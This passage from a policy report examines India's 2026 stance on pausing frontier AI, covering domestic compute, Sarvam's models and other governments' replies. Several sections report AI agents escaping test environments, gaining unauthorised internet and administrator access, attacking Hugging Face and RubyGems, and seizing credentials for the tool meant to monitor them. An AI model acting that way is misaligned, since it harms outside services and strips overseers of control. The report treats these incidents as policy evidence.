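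Most of the objections to the ministry's reasoning turn out to bear on that second question.

### How long India stays behind the frontier

The sources were right that the calls concerned frontier models and that India does not build them. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, and "frontier" describes only how it ranks against other models. A model that could break into a company's servers when it was the best in the world can still do so a year later, when ten others are better.

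People in India can also download and run open-weight models far more capable than any that India has trained. In January, the finance ministry's economists described open-weight models as catching up with closed ones.

Suppose open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months in hacking ability, though the real lag may be longer or shorter. By about January 2027, anyone could then download a model as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack on Hugging Face. They could not necessarily repeat the attack, which also involved a stronger, unreleased system and hundreds of agents working together for days, which takes a great deal of computing power. But if open-weight models keep catching up, being behind the frontier gives India only a delay, while the ministry's sources spoke as though it were a lasting difference in kind.

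After the June cutoff, Indian commentators liked open-weight models because no foreign government could switch them off. For the same reason, no developer can withdraw one from a criminal or restore the safeguards that a user has removed.

The ministry has a good reply to this. An Indian company that downloads a foreign model does not create its capabilities, and the developer would publish the model whatever India did. Pausing Indian research would only leave the country with fewer people who understand such models. Open-weight models may also be further behind the frontier than their benchmark scores suggest, because developers can tune them to do well on well-known tests.

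This reply supports the refusal to pause more strongly than it supports the suggestion that the problem lies elsewhere. If dangerous abilities reach India a few months after they appear in California, how quickly they appear there determines how long Indian banks and hospitals have to prepare.

India may also have some influence over open-weight models. That September it hosted the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia. Mithun MK (2026) reported in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* that Xi Jinping used the summit to propose that members cooperate on open-source AI and large language models. If American companies slowed down and the developers of open-weight models did not, the open-weight models would catch up. India's decision on whether to join such a project, and on what safety conditions, could therefore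 affect frontier AI even if no Indian laboratory ever builds a frontier model.

### Whether the aim could change

The record since 2024 largely supports the claim that India always meant to build applications and models for its own people, although the Cabinet also spoke of global leadership. But a system's purpose does little to settle how risky it is, since a model built for Indian farmers can have the same faults as one built for American lawyers.

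The purpose could change too, and the sources' phrase "not necessarily" allows for that. The pressure came from several directions. Nitin Desai, writing in Business Standard's *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (2026) six days before the sources spoke, wanted a framework to stop India becoming dependent on others and to keep some control over AI. In October, Vincent Belinga, a senior economist at the World Bank, gave more cautious advice. According to webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026), he thought India should mainly spread existing applications through the economy and avoid broad spending on advanced models built from scratch, but also invest selectively in frontier capabilities.

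Belinga's advice is close to the ministry's policy, but it would move some Indian work nearer the frontier. The sources' reason for not pausing, that India is behind, would then begin to stop applying, one project at a time. That reason would be more useful if it came with a level of capability at which India would reconsider. Mithun MK proposed this for the frontier states, with governments agreeing on capability thresholds that would trigger extra testing or a temporary halt, instead of arguing over when artificial general intelligence has arrived. Such a threshold would apply to an Indian model as soon as the model crossed it, whatever its rank in the world.

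### India as a user of frontier models

India uses a great deal of AI made abroad. Yadav said India ranked second in the world for contributions to AI projects on GitHub, the main platform for sharing code. In April, experts in Governance Now's *AI* (2026) called it a paradox that India was among the fastest adopters of AI but still relied heavily on foreign technology.

It is less clear how much India depends on foreign models. According to the report Yadav cited, Indian workers use AI far more often than American workers. But Basu (2026) reported in *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* that only 3.5 per cent of Indian firms paid for AI software or subscriptions, compared with 23.1 per cent in the United States. Both findings could be right if many workers use free versions or pay for AI themselves. In that case, Indian businesses would depend on foreign models more through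 their employees' own use than through company contracts, and companies and regulators would find that use harder to see.

A country can also suffer from a frontier failure without using the model that failed. Hugging Face took no part in OpenAI's test, but it had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure after the attack, as B Ravindran, an AI professor at IIT Madras, and Jayat Joshi pointed out in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (2026), published the day before the ministry's sources spoke. They also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta had all seen agents break out of test environments in some form. Mithun MK added that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service for downloading shared code, two months before they attacked Hugging Face, and that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models gained unauthorised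 access to real organisations.

Three runs in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, which is rare. But the companies run a huge number of these tests, and services like Hugging Face and RubyGems have users everywhere. The next service affected could be Indian, or one that thousands of Indian programmers rely on.

Here too, the ministry could answer that an Indian pause would protect nobody. That is correct, which is why it is not enough to consider only an Indian pause. India cannot make OpenAI's test environments safer by changing its own research. It would have to persuade OpenAI or the American government, alone or with others.

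### Agents as applications

The ministry's sources contrast applications with frontier models, as if applications carried the benefit and frontier models the risk. This contrast fails for AI agents, though that is this report's own analysis and not a published criticism.

To make an agent, a developer connects a capable model to tools such as a web browser, a company's files or its payment system, then gives it a goal and permission to use the tools. The result is an application, and an Indian company can build one without doing any frontier research. Suppose a Pune software firm builds an agent on an American model to keep a hospital's computers up to date. The agent needs an administrator's password to do this, so if the model behaves badly, it will have control of the hospital's systems, and an Indian firm will have granted that control. Such a case is plausible, since Tata Consultancy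 Services already plans to build products on Claude for its clients.

The best reply is that products differ from laboratory tests. The summer's break-ins happened during training and testing. Ravindran and Joshi explain that a laboratory has to turn off the safeguards to measure a model's full capabilities, and that OpenAI then had no monitoring of the agents left. A product sold to a hospital keeps its safeguards and usually logs its actions. The buyer can also limit its permissions, which is much less disruptive than stopping research.

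I find no fault with that as a reason not to pause, but it relies on somebody actually imposing the limits.

Ravindran and Joshi wanted the Indian government to introduce independent checks of AI systems, tiered rules on access, and mandatory incident reporting. They thought India's guidelines were well drafted but the country still lacked a body of experts whose daily job is to measure, monitor and inspect. Until India has such experts, putting applications first does not by itself make its use of AI safer than anyone else's.

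The government seems to have accepted part of this within weeks. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported on 9 November that it was considering asking sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. Such a request would make little sense if frontier models concerned only the countries that build them.

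### Reporting and regulation as the alternative

The ministry's sources cited the duty to report incidents as evidence that India was already dealing with safety. Reporting is useful because an authority that hears of one attack can warn the next likely victim. But an incident can be reported only after it has happened and somebody has noticed it.

The weak point in the summer's incidents was detection. According to Ravindran and Joshi, the trouble at OpenAI began during a training run, before the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. The agents obtained internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six, and OpenAI's staff noticed them only when they crashed a server. Some days after the Hugging Face attack, agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, along with the credentials for the security tool meant to monitor it. OpenAI needed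 about two months, and Hugging Face's disclosure, to work out everything that had happened. If an Indian rule had required companies to report incidents within a few hours, that period would have begun very late, because a company cannot report an incident before it knows about it.

The scope of the existing duty is also in some doubt. The sources said the law on cyber incidents already covers agents that exceed their instructions. CeRAI, a centre for responsible AI at IIT Madras, wrote in a paper on incident reporting that India has no enforcement agency for AI incidents comparable to CERT-In, the national agency for cyber incidents. CeRAI proposed an independent ombudsman. The two positions are partly compatible. An agent that breaks into a server has caused a cyber incident by any definition, but a model that gives thousands of patients the wrong dose may not have, because it has not broken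 into any system.

The ministry planned to go beyond reporting. Vaishnaw had already called regulation necessary, and by 23 October he was saying that AI's risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry postponed the consultation paper for that law in December, citing developments in advanced AI models.

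### What Indian commentators wanted

Many analysts shared the ministry's priorities. On 1 October *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, reported analysts' view that India is not yet pushing the frontier, so its more immediate concern is to widen adoption and manage the consequences. Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) had made a similar argument three days earlier, adding that India still had to build its computing power, models and safeguards. In August the researcher Urvashi Aneja had written in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* (2026) that India's opportunity lay in showing how AI can be useful to real people, not in winning a race to the most advanced model. But she also asked for proper measurement of AI's effects and careful management of India's dependence on others. By December Rudra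 Chaudhuri, a vice president of the Delhi think tank Observer Research Foundation, expected India to become a global model for large-scale adoption, according to webindia123's *India poised to become global model for large-scale AI adoption* (2026).

Basu's figures support these analysts on adoption. If fewer than 4% of Indian firms pay for AI, most of the economic benefit is presumably still to come, and it depends more on training, data and management than on better frontier models.

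Adoption is less obviously the more immediate concern if "immediate" means sooner. Srikanth Velamakanni, the head of the software industry association Nasscom, estimated in Business Today's *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway* (2026) that Indian companies would have five to ten years of work putting AI to use even if innovation stopped at once. Amodei feared a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months. He may well be wrong about the date, but adoption is the nearer concern mainly because India can do something about it alone. That is a good reason to work on adoption, but it does little to justify ignoring the risk Amodei described.

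The CNA analysts' phrase also covers the consequences of adoption, about which the ministry's optimism seems less justified. Outlook Business reported that in June Krishnan told the software industry it had no reason to fear AI's effect on its business. By then, the finance ministry's economists had proposed a council that could defer some uses of AI to protect jobs. So even someone who thinks adoption is the main issue can see a reason for India to slow some of it.

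Other commentators wanted India to take a position on the frontier. Three days before the sources spoke, Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged the government to use the moment to shape AI safety, for India's benefit and as an example to other emerging economies. The day they spoke, Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accepted that Amodei, Altman and Musk might have selfish reasons for their calls, but warned that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The subtitle of Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), a 1 October column named after the Indian principle of non-violence, said that India could not be a bystander to superintelligence.

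These two groups disagree less than it appears. An analyst who wants more AI in Indian schools need not object to slower progress in American laboratories. Mithun MK, who made the most detailed case for restraint, wanted India to combine it with wider access to AI, public computing power and systems in local languages. The IndiaAI Mission already funds much of this.

### Whether India should support a slowdown by others

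Mithun MK wanted India to start negotiations with Washington, Beijing and any other government that has frontier developers, aiming for a limited, temporary slowdown with a fixed review date and third-party inspection. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, much as in Amodei's plan. He thought countries without frontier laboratories deserve a say before they have to absorb the disruption. He published this on 14 September, a week before the ministry's sources gave their answer, so he was criticising the BRICS summit, whose declaration recognised AI's risks but proposed no restraint on frontier development.

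Velamakanni's estimate suggests that such an agreement would do India little harm. If companies have five to ten years of work ahead with today's models, they could wait an extra year or two for the next great advance. V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's chief economic adviser, made a related point in October. According to Free Press Journal's *India Could Benefit If Global AI Boom Falters*, he thought India's small exposure to the AI investment boom could become an advantage if enthusiasm weakened. He was talking about markets, not safety, but neither man described an Indian economy that needs frontier AI to keep advancing at full speed.

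A slowdown might, however, delay the small, inexpensive models on which the applications-first policy depends, because progress at the frontier also makes existing abilities cheaper. Price matters to this policy because a service that an American bank can easily afford can be too expensive for an Indian village school. The length of the delay would depend on the slowdown's design, since Amodei's version would let companies keep improving their models and would not stop them from making existing abilities cheaper.

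Fairness is a more serious worry for a country in India's position. Mithun MK warned that a pause without wider access would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy", with American and Chinese companies at the top. For a similar reason, India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which it regards as discriminatory because the treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. An agreement that capped every country's models at the level the leaders had already reached would invite the same objection, while one that slowed only the leaders would give others time to catch up. India therefore has a strong interest in which kind the frontier states negotiate, and it can't influence the choice if it treats the subject as a matter for other countries.

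Some commentators doubted that a slowdown would happen at all. Das (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?*, quoted the view that business pressure makes it impossible to stop models from improving, and that China might go ahead if the United States stopped. Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026), an editorial of 14 September, called a voluntary slowdown desirable but suspected the companies of "performative virtue signalling". It noted that major AI companies had issued roughly $320 billion in bonds that year, equal to 68 per cent of new long-term borrowing by the US Treasury, and questioned how far such companies would restrain themselves. It concluded that regulation would have to be global because Chinese developers are close behind, but left open whether rivals as fierce as the United States and China could agree on it.

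These doubts count more against relying on the companies' promises than against Indian diplomacy. If companies cannot restrain themselves and two rivals cannot easily trust each other, there is more need for outside governments to press for inspection.

But India's influence has clear limits. PTI's story noted that the Trump administration opposed a halt, arguing that slower development could weaken American leadership and give China an advantage. Krishnan had gone to Washington three months earlier to ask for reliable access to American models. A public call for a slowdown would have put India at odds with the government whose goodwill it needed for that access. This may be one reason officials preferred to say the matter did not concern them, though nothing in the sources' answers confirms it.

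India would also need people who could judge whether a company kept its word. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) argued that if India waits, others will define what AI safety means for the developing world. The finance ministry's economists had already given an Indian safety institute the job of testing high-risk models with foreign partners, so the idea had support inside the government. Mithun MK himself cautioned India against claiming leadership it had not exercised.

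The Indian government could put pressure on frontier AI developers without Washington's agreement by buying services only from those that give an independent body continuing access to their training and testing. The size of India's market could not undo the American export order in June, but companies decide for themselves whether to admit outside evaluators, and a large customer can influence that decision. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit evaluators, so the condition would be a small burden on them and would put pressure mainly on their competitors. India could adopt it without pausing any of its own research.

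## What India was building instead: compute and domestic models

On 28 September, a week after the IT ministry's sources gave their answer, Sweta Kumari added another argument for carrying on, writing in Business Standard that slowing down could delay abilities India is only starting to build. If so, a pause would affect latecomers and leaders differently. If OpenAI trained nothing new for a year, it would still have its existing models, its customers and staff who know how to train the next model. An Indian startup that has trained one or two models would have far less to rely on, and its engineers would lose the practice they most need.

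Nobody had asked Indian startups to stop. Kumari's argument also assumes that India had real AI capabilities to lose by September 2026, and that those capabilities needed more computing power and time to grow.

### More chips than work for them

Vaishnaw gave the fullest figures in a written reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, on 22 July. According to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, the mission had supported 237 projects and approved 9.318 million GPU-hours, and 15 companies were providing the computing power. The project total had been 190 in March. News On AIR, the state broadcaster's news service, reported that 78 of those belonged to government bodies, 46 to startups and small firms, and 27 to researchers or universities.

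The shared pool had 38,231 GPUs in March, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). That is nearly four times the Cabinet's original target. The government describes these GPUs as "onboarded", which doesn't necessarily mean they are running. In June 2025, Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reported that companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs approved by then. They have presumably installed many more since.

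The chips have far more capacity than the work requires. If all 38,231 ran day and night, they would complete the 9.3 million GPU-hours of work in about ten days.

The official total of GPU-hours may be too low. Sarvam's award of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips supported a project costing ₹246.71 crore. At about ₹140 an hour, the lowest bid for that chip, this sum would buy 17.6 million GPU-hours, nearly twice what Vaishnaw reported for all 237 projects. Either much of Sarvam's budget went on other things, or the official total leaves out some of the hours given to model-makers. Even with all 17.6 million hours added, the total would occupy the pool for only a month.

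In October an official said "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The companies had asked for permission to sell computing time abroad at commercial prices until Indian demand picked up, and the government agreed. For the next 10,000 GPUs, the government would instead buy five years of computing time from the winning bidders and hand it out to startups and researchers as they applied.

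That promise could cost between ₹2,500 crore and ₹7,400 crore if the government had to buy every hour, and the mission's whole budget is ₹10,372 crore. Ten thousand chips running for five years supply 438 million GPU-hours, and the official's example prices were ₹57 an hour for an Intel Gaudi 2 and ₹168 for an AMD MI300X. The government could probably get a discount for committing for so long, and users would pay back a share. But if the startups don't come, taxpayers will pay for the idle chips instead of the companies that bought them.

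The long chip shortage in the finance ministry's simulation affected the whole data-centre industry, of which the subsidised pool is a small part. In 2026 that pool lacked projects rather than chips, so a delay in buying more chips would have set India back less than Kumari's argument suggests. The same is not true of a delay in training models, because engineers learn by training them.

### Sarvam's two models

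By July, the mission had chosen 20 proposals for domestic models from 12 companies and research groups. Twelve of the proposals are for large language models, and eight are for small ones meant for particular fields. Only some have led to a finished model.

The best documented domestic models are two from the startup Sarvam AI, announced at the February summit. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token (a word or piece of a word). The larger has about 105 billion parameters but uses about 10 billion at a time, so it takes much less computing power to run than its size implies. The smaller has about 30 billion and uses 2.4 billion.

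According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company trained both models from scratch in India on the mission's computing power. Sarvam 30B powers Samvaad, the company's platform for conversational agents, and can run on a laptop. Sarvam 105B powers Indus, an assistant for harder reasoning and for tasks that involve using software tools. Anyone can download both models.

In Sarvam's own tests, the larger model matched or beat most models of similar size. It scored 98.6 per cent on a standard set of mathematics problems and 81.7 per cent on MMLU Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. It did less well at fixing bugs in real software, solving 45 per cent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 66.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet.

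Sarvam's models compared less well in outside testing. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave them 18 and 12 points on an index that combines several evaluations. Two open-weight models of about the same size as Sarvam 105B, China's GLM-4.5-Air and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, scored 23 and 33. Both sets of results can be correct, because Sarvam's comparison emphasised mathematics and exam questions, at which its model is good, while the outside firm also tested work that Sarvam's table left out. On a hard test of operating a computer by typed commands, Sarvam 105B succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time and GLM-4.5-Air 20.5 per cent.

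Artificial Analysis also found that both Sarvam models tended to guess when they lacked the facts to answer. On a test that penalises such guesses, the larger model scored −60 and the smaller −72. This fault is worse in a model for public services than a low programming score. A farmer who asks about a pesticide dose cannot easily tell whether the answer is a guess, so the developer of the advice service would have to connect the model to a reliable database and check that the model used it.

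Still, the models were a large step forward for Sarvam. Its previous model, Sarvam M, scored 8 points and was adapted from a model by the French company Mistral. A company that adapts someone else's model does not need to learn how to collect and balance trillions of words of training data, or how to keep thousands of chips working on one job. Sarvam had to learn both, and it says it is now ready to train much larger models. This is the best evidence for Kumari's argument, because a halt to Indian training in 2025 would have prevented Sarvam from learning these skills.

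### How good they are in Indian languages

A lower score on a general index matters less if the models do better at the work India wants from them. Sarvam's main evidence that they do is a test in the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. The company wrote 110 questions in English, translated them into each language, and presented each translation in both the language's own script and the Latin letters that many Indians use when texting. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers from different models. The larger Sarvam model won an average of 90 per cent of its comparisons and the smaller one 89 per cent.

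Those are wide margins, but Sarvam designed the test, chose the rivals and published the result. Questions translated from English may also miss what people in Odisha or Manipur would ask. Sarvam is building an Indian alternative to foreign models, but it relied on two of them to mark its work, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which supplied the reference answers. I would trust the direction of the result more than its size until an outside group repeats the test with questions written by native speakers.

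A second advantage, which is easier to measure, is efficiency in Indian languages. Models built mainly for English often break a word in an Indian language into many tokens. Since a model produces its answer one token at a time, and companies usually charge by the token, the same sentence can be slower and more expensive to produce in Odia than in English. Sarvam designed its tokenizer for Indian scripts and reports that it needs fewer tokens per word than other open models, with the greatest savings in languages such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri. If a foreign model needs six tokens per word and Sarvam's needs two, Sarvam's produces the same answer in a third as many steps. For a phone service that answers millions of short questions, that may matter more than a slightly higher score on a mathematics test.

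### BharatGen, speech and video

BharatGen, a research consortium led by IIT Bombay, has built a model called Param2. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), an October paper about a model for Tamil, describes Param2 as another mixture of experts, with 17 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active. According to the paper, Param2 covers English and the same 22 Indian languages, and can call outside software tools. BharatGen's earlier model had 2.9 billion parameters and covered only Hindi and English. Param2 therefore covers far more languages, though that doesn't show how well it answers in them.

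Gnani.ai's contribution is a speech-to-speech model, which takes a spoken question and replies aloud. Such a model could reach people who have trouble reading. Text benchmarks would miss most of what determines its quality, such as whether it works with a village accent on a poor phone line. Vaishnaw named the model in the July reply but did not give its size or any test results. He also gave no test results for Varya, Avataar.ai's 14-billion-parameter video model, and a buyer would need some measure of its quality to judge whether its low price is good value.

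Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reported that models from Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket sometimes beat leading frontier models on regional tests, especially in understanding documents. This is plausible, since frontier developers in California probably did not prioritize documents in languages such as Kannada. The claim would be more convincing if the article included the scores.

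In November, Soket released EKA-1, and ZenteiQ released Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B. On 26 November, Krishnan launched Chariot-1, which consists of a language model and a speech model. According to the ministry, the developer trained both from scratch in India (Prokerala, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the language model has 11 billion parameters, with four billion active, and describes smaller versions for laptops and phones. Its headline is wrong to call Chariot-1 India's first, because Sarvam's models came out months earlier.

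### What 9.3 million GPU-hours can train

GPU-hours measure time, so comparing India's effort with a frontier model means converting them into operations, the individual sums that a chip performs. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ of them a second in the arithmetic used for training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and 40 per cent of the maximum is a reasonable rate for a well-run job. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the calculation is:

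9.318 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

The H100 is a fair assumption because NVIDIA describes it as its most widely deployed GPU in India. But the pool also has slower chips, and some sanctioned hours may not have been used. Many of the 237 projects are running existing models or doing small experiments, so no single model received anything near the total.

For comparison, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the 2025 model from Elon Musk's company, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, more than any other model with a known total. Its figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, is a rougher estimate inferred from the model's test scores. The main stage of training for Sarvam's larger model took an estimated 7 × 10²³ operations. This estimate uses Sarvam's own figures of 10 billion active parameters and 12 trillion tokens, and the rule of thumb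 that training takes six operations per active parameter per token.

| Training run or total | Operations (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B, main stage | 7 × 10²³ |
| All 237 IndiaAI projects, as sanctioned | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The hours sanctioned for all Indian projects combined would thus have been enough to train a model roughly like Claude 3 Opus. Training Grok 4 took about 37 times as much computing as those hours would provide, and about 700 times as much as Sarvam's larger model took. If Sarvam's 17.6 million hours are additional to the official total, Grok 4 still took 13 times as much as the two combined. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a factor of 37 corresponds to a little over two years of growth.

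The real gap was probably wider by September 2026, because companies rarely publish totals for their newest models. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, cites an OpenAI research vice-president as saying that the company used more than 100,000 GPUs for the main stage of training GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September. That many GPUs would use 9.3 million GPU-hours in less than four days.

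So the ministry's sources were right that India was not at the frontier, and no reasonable change to the assumptions would alter that. A limit on very large training runs, one way to slow the frontier, could therefore leave Indian developers unaffected. If governments capped runs at 10²⁶ operations, all 237 projects could continue and still grow several times over. Kumari's worry about lost time applies to a general halt but hardly applies to a limit of this kind.

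The comparison is a less reliable guide to what Indian models can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, and a small model can learn from a bigger one's answers. Sarvam's larger model outscored Claude 4 Sonnet on both mathematics tests the company used to compare them, though Sarvam says the newest foreign models were built with much larger clusters and budgets.

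A shortage of chips explains only part of the gap. If all 38,231 GPUs matched an H100 and could work on a single model for 100 days, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a quarter of Grok 4's total. India cannot do this today because the chips are of many types and sit in different companies' data centres. It could have bought a similar number of chips for one site if it had wanted one very large model, but it chose to spread its chips among hundreds of users.

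Vaishnaw described the aim more ambitiously in September 2025, when he said that the country must remain "at the frontier of AI and other critical technologies", according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. He was probably using "frontier" loosely, to mean up to date. India had never been at the frontier in the sense meant in the calls to slow down a year later.

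### Chips, money and people

These models are built almost entirely on American technology. The GPUs come from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, and two types of Nvidia chip made up more than three-quarters of the 18,693 that the government approved in the first round of bidding. Sarvam says it developed its training pipeline in-house, but Nvidia reports that Sarvam trained on more than 4,096 H100s with Nvidia's networking and training software.

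India's models are still sovereign to a degree. Once Sarvam has trained a model, nobody in Washington can switch it off the way the US government switched off Fable 5 in June, and chips already in India will keep working for years. But a larger model would need new chips, and India has no domestic industry to make them. After an export ban, it could keep using what it has but could not easily improve on it.

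Funding is a longer-standing gap. Epoch AI estimates the cost of one data centre, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion, about 28 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. It has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. India does not need a data centre like that to build a good Bengali speech model, but its model-makers still lack investors willing to wait for returns, and chip subsidies do not cover the cost of engineers or data. The five-year purchase guarantee is meant to attract investors to the companies that own the chips and does not directly help those that train models.

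The mission's work on skills reaches many people but trains few specialists. By July, more than 2.65 million people had completed its general course, YUVA AI for All, and 27 laboratories had taught more than 2,500 students. The mission had also awarded 686 fellowships, from undergraduate to doctoral level, at 178 institutions, but probably only a minority went to people who will train large models. India's applications-first approach requires millions of people who can use AI sensibly, but the idle chips suggest that the country also has too few people with projects large enough to need that hardware.

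### Who uses the models

Use matters most for an applications-first policy, but the published figures on it are limited. The mission's competitions had produced 62 prototypes and 20 working solutions by July, and *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) repeated both numbers in August. In October the Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates the central ministries, listed 762 problems that AI might solve in 62 ministries and departments. According to EconoTimes' *India Identifies 762 Government Problem Statements for Potential AI Solutions* (2026), the government set no date for turning the list into working projects.

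A count of solutions can overstate or understate their reach, since one good service for farmers could serve more people than a hundred small ones. The number of people served each month and the share of answers that were right would be much more informative. Without these figures, it is hard to tell whether domestic models are doing the everyday work the government wanted them for.

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, thinks ChatGPT's popularity in India is a poor measure of the country's progress in AI. In Business Today's *India's ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026), he compares the present with colonial trade, when India exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth. Now, he says, it exports data and imports intelligence, and it risks becoming a digital colony. Raghavan has a commercial interest in this argument because Sarvam sells its own models. The comparison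 is also imperfect, since a foreign model may well make an Indian programmer more productive, which imported cloth did not do for Indian weavers. But he is right that heavy use of ChatGPT does little to build Indian models. Those models improve when people use them and report problems, and Sarvam has to win those users from products that are better known and, on general tests, more capable.

### Indian models for defence and aerospace

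The government can create some of that demand itself. Under the November plan, sectors such as defence and aerospace would prefer Indian models. An official told Business Standard that the government might also ask critical departments, in the states as well as in Delhi, to avoid foreign companies' frontier models and agents completely. Defence bodies were already developing air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks, and officials had asked them to review where the mission's models could help. Five days earlier, Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026) had reported that the new models from Soket and ZenteiQ could run on air-gapped systems.

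Much of this fits an applications-first policy, since an army's need for models that work without an internet connection is an obvious domestic one. A small model running inside a base can summarise maintenance records without the records leaving the base, and no foreign order can interrupt it.

The rule fits an applications-first policy less well where it would choose a model by its country of origin. Such a policy should start from the task and use whatever does it best at an acceptable risk. For some tasks, that might be a foreign open-weight model running on an Indian computer with no outside connection. This would keep data in India, and no one abroad could switch the model off, though it might contain faults or hidden behaviour that Indian engineers would struggle to find. A ban on foreign companies' frontier models could rule out this option, depending on how officials define those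 models.

One official defended the idea by saying that some domestic models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading frontier models. That figure means little without a specified test, because results vary widely between tests. In Sarvam's published results, its larger model scored 98 per cent as high as Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, on the MMLU Pro exam and 68 per cent as high on software repair. On the typed-command test, it scored about 7 per cent as high as GLM-4.5-Air, which was not a frontier model.

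People who defend military networks spend much of their day typing commands. OpenAI has judged that Astra can find unknown software flaws and devise attacks on well-protected systems without step-by-step human help, and it offered the full version first to trusted security organisations. An Indian department that refused all such tools might face attackers who use them. Letting a small, separate team test defences with a foreign model, on copies of systems that hold no secrets, would be safer than banning the model everywhere.

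The plan could also move Indian developers towards the frontier. The official said the government was in constant talks with the companies about expanding the scope of their models so that crucial sectors could rely on them. Models for translation or record-keeping need not have dangerous abilities. But if the armed forces want an Indian replacement for Astra in cyber defence, that model would have to be able to find and exploit flaws in other people's systems, and its developer would need the kind of testing and containment demanded of American companies in the September calls.

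## How other governments answered, September to November 2026

On 21 September, the day IT ministry sources said that India had no reason to pause, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a call for control of frontier models. None of the countries that signed it that day was home to one of the four biggest laboratories. Other governments answered over the following week at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in New York. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier.

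Slowing frontier development and letting other countries inspect it are separate matters, and some governments rejected the first while accepting the second.

### The United States

The United States gave the clearest refusal. On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei and Altman were among four speakers from outside government, who all told the Council that rapid progress was creating risks, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

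Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes him as saying that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", or to constrain it with new global structures. The Center on International Cooperation noted his warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

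The administration's main reason, as PTI had reported, was that slower development could give China an advantage.

That is a good reason for the United States not to slow down alone, but a much weaker reason not to slow down together with China, since neither country would then gain on the other. A joint slowdown would work only if each country could check what the other was doing, however, and Kratsios rejected new international structures that might do the checking. Without a way to verify Chinese promises, the administration's distrust of China is hard to test, and Washington can always say it has no grounds to believe them.

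Washington accepts government control of frontier models, but Kratsios objected to giving anyone else a say in it. In June the United States had ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models from all foreigners, and it was still holding back others. Kratsios told the Council that the United States wanted its allies and partners "to share in the benefits of this technology". Indian companies that had lost Fable 5 overnight would want to know the terms.

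### China, and a deal on incidents

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, was less direct about speed. 尚 and 谭 report that he asked countries to give development and security equal weight. According to ABC News, he also said every country should be able to choose its own AI technology, accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony", and urged governments to promote open-source models. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasted the American rejection of international controls with China's call for shared governance.

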